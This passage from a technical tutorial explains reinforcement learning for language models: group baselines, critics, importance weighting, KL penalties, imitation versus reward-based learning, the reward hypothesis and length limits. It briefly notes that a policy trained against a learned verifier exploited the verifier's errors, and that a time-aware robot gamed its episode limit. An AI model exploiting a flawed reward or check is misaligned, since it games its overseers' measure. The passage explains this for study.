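The gradient describes only small changes around the current policy. The slope for the logit of *b* as the second token after *a* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, larger than either slope at the first step. So training will at first make the model more likely to choose *b* after *a*, while also making *a* itself rarer. If the model comes to choose *b* often enough after *a*, *a* may become the better first token.

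### Baselines from a group of answers

The value of the prompt is a good baseline, but it is unknown in practice. One can instead sample K answers to the same prompt and use the mean reward of the others as each answer's baseline. Lambert explains that leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. GRPO uses the mean of the whole group. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that, compared with leaving the answer out, this only shrinks every advantage by a factor of (K − 1)/K, which is 7/8 for a group of eight. The original GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the objective.

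Group means are imprecise. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the leave-one-out baseline has a standard error of 0.19 with eight answers and 0.13 with sixteen, but a batch of fixed size holds only half as many prompts when each gets sixteen answers. Even a perfect group mean would stay at 0.66 after the two-token policy had written *b*, although the state value is then 0.9.

### Learning state values with a second network

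A critic is a network that learns to estimate V(s) for every partial answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in early work on human feedback, trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic takes the prompt and the tokens so far as input and outputs an estimate, which training moves towards the return the answer eventually received.

How much damage a bad critic does depends on how the program uses it. Write V̂ for the critic's estimate. The one-step error is

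δ<sub>h</sub> = r(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) + V̂(s<sub>h+1</sub>) − V̂(s<sub>h</sub>)

and generalized advantage estimation combines these errors into

Â<sub>h</sub> = δ<sub>h</sub> + λ δ<sub>h+1</sub> + λ<sup>2</sup> δ<sub>h+2</sub> + …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave G<sub>h</sub> − V̂(s<sub>h</sub>). The critic is then only a baseline, and its mistakes add noise without changing the average gradient. When λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's estimate over one token, plus any reward at that step. This is far less noisy, but errors in the critic now push training in the wrong direction.

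Suppose a critic for the two-token policy outputs 0.66 everywhere. With λ = 1, the first-step gradient is still −0.096 on average. With λ = 0, the first token's estimated advantage is always 0.66 − 0.66 = 0, so the policy never learns which first token is better.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a real failure of this sort. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with λ = 0.95, a common default. At that setting, the weight of the final reward for a token 100 steps earlier is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent, so the critic learned almost nothing from it about the early part of a long answer. They had also started the critic from a reward model trained to score finished answers, which gave low scores to unfinished ones. This made early tokens look better than they were, and the model's answers became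 shorter.

The resulting model scored 5.6 per cent on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, while a model trained with GRPO scored 35.8. Yuan and colleagues then trained the critic before the policy, with λ = 1 for the critic and 0.99 for the policy, and the score rose to 41.9. With λ = 1 for both, the score was 29.4, so some reliance on the critic helped once the critic was good enough. Venkatraman and colleagues also got higher rewards with λ very slightly below 1 than with λ = 1.

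### Why critics fit long texts badly

Even critics that help training can miss most of the changes in value within an answer. Like *Cliff Tokens*, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimated state values by repeated continuation. It did this at 19 points in each of 64 mathematics answers, with at least 128 continuations per point. Where these values rose or fell sharply, the critic's estimates often stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

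*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with about 5,000 partial solutions. On solutions it had not trained on, a PPO critic had an average error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the plain group mean. Most of the critic's estimates were close to the group mean, so it added little despite requiring a second network. Each reference value came from only 20 continuations, so part of both errors is noise in the reference. A simple rule that averaged the rewards of all solutions containing the same intermediate numbers did better, with an error of 0.136.

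One cause is the training target, which for a correct answer is 1 at every token, including those from which the model usually fails. Li and colleagues show that the critic's squared error on one answer is the sum of the squared distance between its mean estimate and the outcome, and the variance of its estimates within the answer. So for any single answer, the loss penalises the critic for distinguishing good states from bad ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true state values would still give the lowest average loss, because different answers pass through similar states and end differently. But a long text almost never recurs, so the network has to generalise from one outcome per text. Neighbouring states also differ by a single token and produce nearly identical updates, so 5,000 tokens provide far less information than 5,000 independent examples would.

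A critic's target is also inherently hard to estimate. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, divide the task into knowing what would count as a correct answer and predicting how the policy will continue. For a hard problem, the first part alone can amount to solving the problem. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that a network which outputs a number after one pass through a fixed number of layers may be unable to represent some value functions, however well it is trained. The argument rests on specially constructed problems, so it doesn't establish how often this limit matters for ordinary text. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* that every improvement in the policy also changes the state values the critic has to learn.

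### Better critics

Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three or four well-separated points in each answer. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 37.6 per cent with ordinary PPO to 45.6 per cent, compared with 39.3 per cent for GRPO. For a model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent. With three randomly chosen points, the smaller model scored 36.6 per cent. Random points also make the critic's training sparse, so sparseness alone can't explain the gain, and the mechanism seems unsettled.

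Another approach gives the critic information that the policy doesn't have, which is legitimate because the critic is used only during training. To leave the average gradient unchanged at λ = 1, the extra information must not depend on the token just chosen, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition, as do other answers to the same prompt with their rewards. The answer's own reward doesn't meet it, and a critic given that reward would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

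Venkatraman and colleagues compared a group mean, an ordinary critic and a critic with such extra information, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of short puzzles, but did slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs and clearly worse on Sudoku. The critic with extra information led to the highest reward on all three. Its advantage over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where it was given the solved grid and so didn't have to work out whether a half-filled one could still be completed.

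Manvi and colleagues call their version in-context value learning. Their critic estimates the value of a partial answer using up to 31 other answers to the same problem, each labelled with its reward. They compared its estimates with the success rates of real continuations.

| Part of the answer | Squared error, ordinary critic | Squared error, critic with other answers |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
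| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The comparison covers 16 answers at nine points each, with eight continuations per point, so its figures are rough. The effect on training gives stronger evidence. Manvi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 fresh answers and tested it on AIME 2025. With λ = 0, which relies entirely on the critic, the model scored 29.3 per cent with the new critic and 11.5 per cent with an ordinary one. With λ = 0.99, the scores were 16.6 and 17.3 per cent respectively, so the gain appeared only when training relied on the finer estimates.

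GRPO scored 19.0 with the same number of fresh answers. That comparison is less even because both critics, unlike GRPO, had first learned from a large set of earlier answers. The critic also stayed fixed during this short run, so the experiment does not show how well it would follow a policy that changes over thousands of steps.

### Reusing answers from an earlier policy

The policy gradient is an average over answers from the current policy. After one update, the answers already collected come from a slightly different policy, and throwing them away would waste most of the computing work. Importance weighting corrects for the difference. If an old policy μ wrote the answers, the value of the new policy π is

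J(π) = E<sub>τ∼μ</sub> [ w(τ) R(τ) ], where w(τ) = π(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) / μ(a<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>) × … × π(a<sub>H</sub> | s<sub>H</sub>) / μ(a<sub>H</sub> | s<sub>H</sub>)

In the earlier example, the second policy starts with *a* or *b* with equal probability, so answers that start with *a* get the weight 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and those that start with *b* get 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Weighting the old policy's correct answers this way gives 0.30 × 0.83 + 0.36 × 1.25 = 0.70, which is the second policy's exact value, and requires no new samples.

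With long texts, the weight is a product of thousands of ratios, so small differences compound. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the weight's variance, assuming for simplicity that the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ<sup>2</sup>. After t tokens, the variance of the weight is e<sup>tσ²</sup> − 1. If the two policies typically differ by 5 per cent on each token (σ = 0.05), the variance is about 0.28 after 100 tokens, 11 after 1,000 and 72 billion after 10,000. At that length, a few answers with enormous weights would determine nearly the whole estimate.

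Practical methods avoid this but introduce some bias. PPO and GRPO weight each token by its own ratio only, which corrects for the choice of that token but not for the change in how likely the policy is to reach that point in the text. They also clip the ratio. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 and a token has a positive advantage, the update stops raising its probability once the ratio passes 1.2. In the example, *b* has a ratio of 1.25 under the second policy, so these old answers would not raise its probability any further.

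Cai and colleagues keep the ratios of all earlier tokens but take the t-th root of their product, which makes the variance shrink with length. They report relative gains over GRPO of up to 48 per cent on mathematics and 12 per cent on programming. The product is the correct weight and taking its root changes it, so this method is also a compromise. In the analysis by Su and colleagues, batch reuse, policy drift and clipping each add a separate term to the bound on PPO's error, and more training steps alone do not remove those terms.

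### When training maximises something else

Many systems don't maximise J(π) alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

J<sub>β</sub>(π) = J(π) − β × E [ Σ<sub>h</sub> KL( π(· | s<sub>h</sub>) ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>(· | s<sub>h</sub>) ) ]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. At each state it is the average of log π(a | s) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(a | s) over actions drawn from π, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The coefficient β sets how strongly J<sub>β</sub> penalises departing from the reference, so the policy that maximises J<sub>β</sub> is generally not the one with the highest policy value.

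Let the first two-token policy be the reference. The second policy differs from it only at the first token, where the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020. Moving to the second policy raises the value from 0.66 to 0.70. With β = 1, the penalised objective also rises, to about 0.68. With β = 2, it falls to just under 0.66, so training would not make this change even though it makes more answers correct.

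Training methods apply the penalty in different places. According to Lambert, PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, methods with a leave-one-out baseline subtract the total penalty from the reward for the whole answer, and GRPO usually adds it as a separate term in the training loss. A chart labelled "reward" may therefore show returns before or after the penalty. If it shows returns before the penalty, the curve can rise while the quantity being maximised stays flat.

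Lambert adds that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0 because a model can't exploit a rule-based check the way it can exploit a reward model. Without the penalty, the curve roughly follows the policy value on the training prompts. Li and colleagues used batches of 64 prompts with eight answers each. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean reward of such a batch would have a standard error of about four percentage points, enough to hide the improvement from many individual updates.

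## Why expected total reward is used to judge models

Policy value scores the answers a model writes itself. A simpler measure, the probability the model gives to a file of good answers, can rank models wrongly. Suppose the file for the two-token problem holds only the answer *ab*. The policy from the worked example gives *ab* a probability of 0.30. Another policy writes *ab* half the time and *aa* the other half, so it scores higher on this measure, at 0.50. But it is right only 50 per cent of the time, while the first policy is right 66 per cent of the time because it often writes *ba*, which is also correct. Policy value ranks the first policy higher because it counts those *ba* answers too.

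The policy value also works with almost any scorer. The REINFORCE formula uses the return only as a multiplier, so training doesn't require calculating how the score would change if the text changed slightly. The scorer can therefore be a person or a test suite that outputs only pass or fail.

Finally, expected total reward puts very different systems on one scale. A pretrained model, a model that imitates experts and a program that samples ten answers and submits the best one are all policies. If they have the same prompts, reward and horizon, we can compare them by subtracting their values. Theorists use such differences to calculate how much data a training method needs to come close to an expert.

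### Learning from solutions or from scores

Setlur and colleagues used this scale to compare two ways of improving a base model. An imitation method gets only n correct solutions written by an expert, while a reward-based method gets only n solutions written by the base model and the reward for each. The expert is the best policy within a fixed distance of the base model, which matches developers' common practice of sampling many solutions from the base model and keeping the correct ones as examples. The reward is the bi-level one, which is 1 for every token from the first correct solution onward, so values can be as high as H.

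The outcome depends on two properties of the base model. One is heterogeneity, σ<sup>2</sup>, which measures how much the return varies between solutions to the same problem. It is the expected sum, over all steps, of the variance of the expert's action value Q across the tokens the policy might choose. If the two-token policy is its own expert, the first token contributes 0.038 and the second 0.186, for a total of 0.224, which is the variance of a return that equals 1 with probability 0.66. Under the bi-level reward, σ can be a sizeable fraction of H, because a model may solve a problem after 100 tokens in one run and after 5,000 in the next.

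Anti-concentration means that the base model has a reasonable chance of beating its own average. For every problem, at least a fraction c of the base model's solutions must exceed its mean return by at least σ√κ, where κ measures how far the expert departs from the base model on that problem. If such solutions are too rare, a method that learns from the model's own attempts won't find them.

When the base model is heterogeneous, every imitation method falls short of some possible expert by at least order H/√n. When the model is also anti-concentrated, a simple reward-based method falls short by at most order H/n.

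The difference comes from what each method has to learn. If an expert sometimes takes a short route and sometimes a long one, an imitator has to learn how often the expert takes each. It can estimate that frequency from n demonstrations only to within about 1/√n, and with this reward, each unit of error can lower the expected total reward by up to H. The reward-based method doesn't need the frequency. It collects all the verifiers that agree closely with its n labels. A verifier that misjudged many more than one in n solutions would probably have disagreed with some label, so the remaining ones have an average error of about H/n. The method then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those verifiers.

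If n grows in proportion to H, then H/√n becomes √H and H/n stays constant. The numbers below leave out constants and logarithms.

| Horizon H | Data points n | Imitation, H/√n | Reward-based, H/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

The gap in the first two rows grows from 9 to 99, but the maximum return grows from 100 to 10,000, so imitation's shortfall drops from 10 per cent of the maximum to 1 per cent. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that imitators solve a smaller share of problems as budgets and data grow together. However, Setlur and colleagues argue that the gap involves more than speed. They say the best expert can keep improving at large budgets only by solving new problems, so a method that stays close to it must solve them too.

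The reward-based bound also has c in its denominator. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about a quarter of the base model's correct solutions beat the average by the required margin when κ was 0.5, so c is roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. For a problem that the model solves 4 per cent of the time, c is about 0.01, and dividing by it makes the bound a hundred times larger. The guarantee is therefore weak for problems the base model rarely solves.

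### Experiments with a verifier

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task in which an answer is correct once it contains a hidden five-token sequence that depends on the prompt. They trained GPT-2 models with 1,024 prompts. As the token budget grew, the model trained to imitate the expert fell further behind it, while the model trained by reinforcement learning against a learned verifier nearly matched the expert up to a much larger budget. Beyond that budget, the second model also fell behind, probably because the verifier had become less accurate and the policy exploited its errors. When the researchers made the base model less heterogeneous, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

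The experiments on MATH used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The imitation method trained a model on a random number of wrong solutions followed by a right one, so that it would learn to keep trying until it succeeded. The reward-based method was best-of-N, which samples N solutions from the base model and submits the one that a trained verifier rates highest. Best-of-N used tokens eight times as efficiently as imitation with 16,384 training examples, and used training data six times as efficiently with a budget of 4,096 tokens.

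Full reinforcement learning required too much compute at these lengths, so the MATH results show the benefit of using a verifier to select answers and are weaker evidence about training on rewards. The imitation data may also have exaggerated the gap, because it included a random number of wrong attempts, which adds the kind of variation that is harmful according to the theorem. Another comparison avoids this problem by using s1, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of Google's Gemini. Best-of-N with short answers beat s1 at equal numbers of tokens. However, imitation did better than best-of-N on the MATH problems where returns varied little.

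### When imitation error does not grow with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about imitation than the older theory did. In the older theory, an imitator that makes one mistake ends up in unfamiliar states and may lose all the remaining reward. If every step can give a reward of 1, the loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

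Language models learn to imitate by minimising the logarithmic loss, the sum of −log π(a<sub>h</sub> | s<sub>h</sub>) over the tokens of an example. This sum is also −log of the probability of the whole text, so training fits complete trajectories. Suppose the expert is one of the policies in the set Π that the model can represent, and always makes the same choice in the same state. With probability 1 − δ, the imitator's shortfall is then at most

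8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set and R is the largest possible total reward. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, R is 1 and the horizon doesn't appear. If the logarithm is 50, then 10,000 examples bring the shortfall to 0.04 or less for answers of any length. The formula is more useful for its shape than for its numbers. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of up to 11 billion, so a literal reading would require more examples than anyone has.

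Errors still accumulate over a long text. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing 1,000 tokens without a mistake. But the error per token can fall as the texts get longer, because the same weights produce every token and longer examples therefore supply more to learn from. If each position had its own weights, log|Π| would grow with the horizon and this advantage would disappear.

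For an expert that makes random choices, the leading term of the bound becomes σ × √(log|Π|/n), where σ can be as large as R. With the bi-level reward, R equals H, which gives the H/√n of Setlur and colleagues, who built their lower bound on this work. So the two papers agree, and the horizon appears in the comparison because the total reward can be as large as H. If we divide every return by H, the bounds become 1/√n for imitation and 1/n for the reward-based method. The reward-based method still needs less data, but its advantage no longer grows with the length of the answer.

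Foster and colleagues tested their result by training imitators on runs of different lengths. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the imitators' shortfall in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did when a language model had to close sequences of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy, and the expert network's weights grew larger as the sequences got longer. Long proofs and programs are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task. The shortfall can also grow with length if the model cannot represent the expert's policy.

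### Why a reward model helps without new information

It is not obvious why developers would train a policy on a reward model's scores instead of directly on the human comparisons. The reward model can lose information from those comparisons but cannot add any, and the answers that the policy samples later contain no new human judgements. One direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

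Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it produces the same policy as training the policy directly. A policy's log-probability for an answer can serve as a score. The result holds if reward models can express exactly the scores that policies can express in this way, and if training always finds the best solution.

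In practice, the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise texts both directly on human comparisons and through a reward model, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser (DPO). For the reward-model route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and the worst. This route's summaries won more often when GPT-4o was the judge. More training data could not explain this, because nearly tripling the number of prompts for the sampled summaries barely changed the result. A second round of training with the reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

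Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is often easier than writing, as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one. A simple scoring rule can be learned from fairly few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training has to search all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

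The puzzle is smaller when a program checks every new answer, because each check adds information about the task. But the difference between judging and writing still matters, because a developer who can't write a good proof may have a program that can check one, and estimating the policy value requires only the check.

### The reward hypothesis

The arguments so far are that expected total reward is convenient and that methods which use it learn well. A more ambitious argument is that it can represent any goal. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time, an idea called the reward hypothesis.

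*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is everything an agent observed and did. Running a policy produces such a lottery. For the hypothesis to hold, the preferences must meet five conditions.

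| Condition | What it requires of lotteries A, B and C | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy both matter, but there is no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| Independence | Mixing the same share of C into both A and B does not change which is better | At most 2 per cent of answers may contain an error |
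| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety has absolute priority, and usefulness only breaks ties |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same first step before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step | The second action must differ from the first |

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if the first four axioms hold, each history can be given a numerical utility so that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. We can set the utility of the worst history to 0 and that of the best to 1. If a history is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. Continuity guarantees that every history has such a break-even probability.

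The fifth condition breaks the utility of a history into rewards for single steps. If the history starts with step t and continues with h, its utility is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor. When γ is always 1, utility is the plain total that the policy value averages. Bowling and colleagues proved that the preferences meet all five conditions if and only if such rewards and discounts exist, and they provide a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean.

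This makes the hypothesis true for some goals and false for others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts all five conditions, perhaps without noticing. For example, they accept completeness because any two numbers can be compared. A reward that covers happiness and justice therefore sets a rate of exchange between them, even if the designer had none in mind.

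### Goals that rewards for single steps cannot express

Most of the objections concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

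Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, and the two policies that repeat an action are optimal too. When the researchers generated random goals of this type in small environments, nearly every setting they tried included some goals that no Markov reward could express.

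*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines three common kinds of goal, the first of which is caution about risk. Someone may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a mean of 5.5. Economists describe such preferences by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The paper proves that no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve over all conceivable trajectories. If two Markov rewards put all trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a constant and a scale factor.

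When a goal has several objectives, a single reward can provably reproduce its ranking of policies only if the ranking is based on a weighted sum of the objectives. This rules out giving one objective absolute priority, or ranking policies by their lowest average score on any objective. Other goals concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A reward can express such a goal in one known environment, but in general no single reward expresses it in all environments.

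Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, explain how maximising a weighted sum can rule out a balanced compromise. Suppose every answer gets one score for usefulness and one for tact. One model always scores 1 and 0, another always scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme models gets at least 0.5 and the balanced model gets 0.4, so the balanced model never wins. Vamplew and colleagues mention language as a case where people have several aims at once, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. They were responding to the claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, which is later and broader than Sutton's hypothesis, but their argument about weights applies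 to both.

### What changes when the state is a text

Many of these objections do not apply to written answers. The state is the whole text so far, so two different answers never end in the same state. A developer can therefore assign any score to any finished answer as a reward on the last token. This reward is still Markov because the final state contains the whole answer.

The small example with two actions shows the difference. The verifier in the two-token problem accepts only *ab* and *ba*, so the two actions must differ. It can check this because the state before the second token includes the first. Bowling and colleagues point out more generally that the first four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, but they warn that such a reward could require more memory than an agent or observer has. For a written answer, the text itself records the history.

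A developer can also build caution about risk into the final score by using the square root of the return as the reward. The reliable 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble on 11 scores 1.66 on average, so the cautious choice wins. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception: when the possible trajectories form a tree, as they do in text, a Markov reward can transform the return in any way. They give it little weight because a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward might not work in another one. That is a serious concern for a robot, but when a model writes an answer, the developer already knows exactly how the environment behaves.

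The balanced model can also win if the developer sets each answer's reward to the lower of its two scores. The balanced model then gets 0.4 and the extreme models get 0. The earlier limitation came from combining the scores with a weighted sum.

Judging agents takes a little more care because their record may leave out something that matters, such as a file that changed without the agent reading it. A checker that inspects the environment can still take such a change into account. It can also test some goals about what remains possible, for instance by trying to restore a database from its backup after the agent has finished. Such a checker is specific to one environment, so the objection about unfamiliar environments still applies.

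A reward function can exist without anyone being able to compute it. For example, some function gives every essay exactly the score it deserves, but developers have to approximate it with a verifier, a reward model or a panel of readers.

### Goals about the whole distribution of answers

Policy value has a limitation even if every finished answer is scored perfectly. It is the sum of all returns, each multiplied by the probability of its trajectory, so it is linear in those probabilities. If a system flips a fair coin before each answer to choose between model B and model C, its value is exactly halfway between theirs, so it can never be higher than both, whatever the reward.

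The mixture is the best choice for some reasonable goals. Suppose model B gives useful answers 90 per cent of the time and makes errors 4 per cent of the time, while model C is useful 50 per cent of the time and makes no errors. An equal mixture of the two is useful 70 per cent of the time, with errors 2 per cent of the time. If the goal is to be as useful as possible with errors in at most 2 per cent of answers, the mixture is the best of the three, because B exceeds the limit and C is less useful.

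The obvious remedy is to penalize errors. If a useful answer scores 1 and an error loses 10, all three systems have a value of 0.5. B has the highest value if the penalty is smaller, and C does if it is larger. No reward, whatever the penalty, gives the mixture a higher value than both B and C.

This goal breaks two of the five conditions, independence and continuity. The mixture is better than B because B exceeds the limit. If C answers half of the prompts and the mixture answers the rest, the system is 60 per cent useful with 1 per cent errors. With B in place of the mixture, it is 70 per cent useful with 2 per cent errors. Both systems are within the limit and the one with B is better, so independence fails. Continuity fails because C ranks between the mixture and B, but adding even a small share of B to the mixture pushes it over the limit. Bowling and colleagues use an example of the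 same form and conclude that such constrained goals fall outside the hypothesis.

The theorem on several objectives also holds for text, because it concerns a policy's average on each objective. Choosing between the two extreme models by coin flip gives an average of 0.5 on both usefulness and tact. Someone who ranks systems by the lower of the two averages should prefer this mixture to either model alone, but no reward ranks it above both. A fixed score for each answer also cannot require variety across repeated answers, because variety is a property of the distribution.

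Training objectives often include nonlinear terms. The KL penalty is one, because the penalty on an answer depends on how likely the policy is to write it. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, works similarly. Swamy and colleagues show that when this bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to the answer's reward. In the two-token problem, this policy writes *ab* and *ba* 37 per cent of the time each and the two wrong answers 13 per cent each. Its policy value is 0.73, although a policy that always wrote *ab* would score 1.

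In an evaluation, a developer can avoid the problem by reporting more than one average. The usefulness rate and the error rate are both policy values, each with its own reward, and the developer can apply the 2 per cent limit to the pair. The developer can also change priorities easily later, because the value under any weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the separate values.

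## What the horizon counts and what it leaves out

The policy value counts only reward that arrives within the first H steps, even if the reward scores every text perfectly. H is an upper limit, such as 32,768 tokens for a written answer or 50 turns for an agent, and most runs end sooner because the model stops on its own. The policy value therefore depends on how developers score the runs that reach the limit, and it ignores what happens to the user afterwards.

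### Stopping as an action

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) explains how a formula with exactly H terms can describe a model that chooses its own answer length. The stop token is an ordinary member of the vocabulary, so it has a probability at every step. When the model chooses it, the answer receives a reward of 1 or 0 and enters the finished state, where the remaining steps add only zeros. If the model hasn't stopped by step H, the program ends the answer and runs the verifier on what has been written so far.

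Stopping has an action value like any other action, and the horizon affects whether it is the best choice. Suppose a model has drafted an answer that is right with probability 0.70, so stopping now is worth 0.70. Checking the work would raise that probability to 0.80, but with a 15 per cent chance of hitting the limit before the model writes its final answer. Checking is then worth 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so training will teach the model to stop. If a longer limit reduced the risk to 2 per cent, checking would be worth about 0.78, and training would teach the model to check instead.

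### Real endings and interruptions

A run may end at the limit because the task itself lasts a fixed time, or because a developer interrupts it for convenience, for example to give a robot more varied practice. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) draw this distinction in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*.

If the time limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on how much time is left. Suppose an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but loses 1 at every step after the jump. With five steps, jumping immediately gives 1 − 4 = −3, and jumping at the last step gives 1. An agent that can't tell how much time is left does best by never jumping. A simulated one-legged robot that did know the time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued.

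A language model can count the tokens it has written, but the number remaining also depends on H, which the text doesn't contain unless someone puts it in the prompt. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough when the limit never changes, but developers of language models often change it between stages of training and between training and use.

If the limit is only a convenience, scoring the interruption as an ending gives the wrong number. The remedy of Pardo and colleagues is to add the estimated state value at the point of interruption. In the notation used earlier, the learning target for a step is

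r(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) at a real ending, and r(s<sub>h</sub>, a<sub>h</sub>) + V̂(s<sub>h+1</sub>) everywhere else, including at a time limit

with V̂ discounted if later rewards are. With this change, a robot that practised in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. For text, a chain of reasoning cut off at token 8,000 that would have reached the right answer 70 per cent of the time would count as 0.7, where a verifier gives it 0. This requires a critic that judges unfinished reasoning well, and many training programs for language models have no critic at all.

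### Scoring answers that run out of room

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that handles long answers without a critic. The verifier gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so sound reasoning cut off at the length limit scored the same as a mistake. The developers first tried "overlong filtering", which leaves cut-off answers out of the update. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 per cent.

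They later added a penalty that grows with length. For an answer of |y| tokens it is

- 0 if |y| ≤ 16,384
- (16,384 − |y|) / 4,096 if |y| is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 beyond that

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that always writes that much and is right 90 per cent of the time has a value of 0.3, while a model that gives short answers and is right 70 per cent of the time has a value of 0.4. In the experiment, adding the graded penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 per cent. The developers added their techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on the techniques already in place, and a three-point difference on such a small test may be partly due to chance.

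Filtering changes what training maximises. Let f be the probability that an answer finishes in time and c the accuracy of finished answers, so that the policy value with rewards of 1 and 0 is f × c. If the program drops unfinished answers and uses c as the baseline for the rest, the policy gradient becomes

∇(f c) − c ∇f = f ∇c

This raises the accuracy of finished answers but gives the model no incentive to finish. Suppose one model finishes 70 per cent of its answers and gets 80 per cent of those right, while another finishes 95 per cent and gets 65 per cent of those right. The second model has the higher policy value, 0.62 to 0.56, even though its finished answers are less accurate.

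Whether this matters depends on which answers exceed the length limit, and later experiments support this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained models with 8 billion parameters under several length limits. Filtering helped clearly at 8,000 tokens but very little at 20,000. At the longer limit, many of the cut-off answers were repeating themselves and would never have stopped, so they deserved bad scores. Models trained with filtering also wrote longer answers at that limit than those trained without it.

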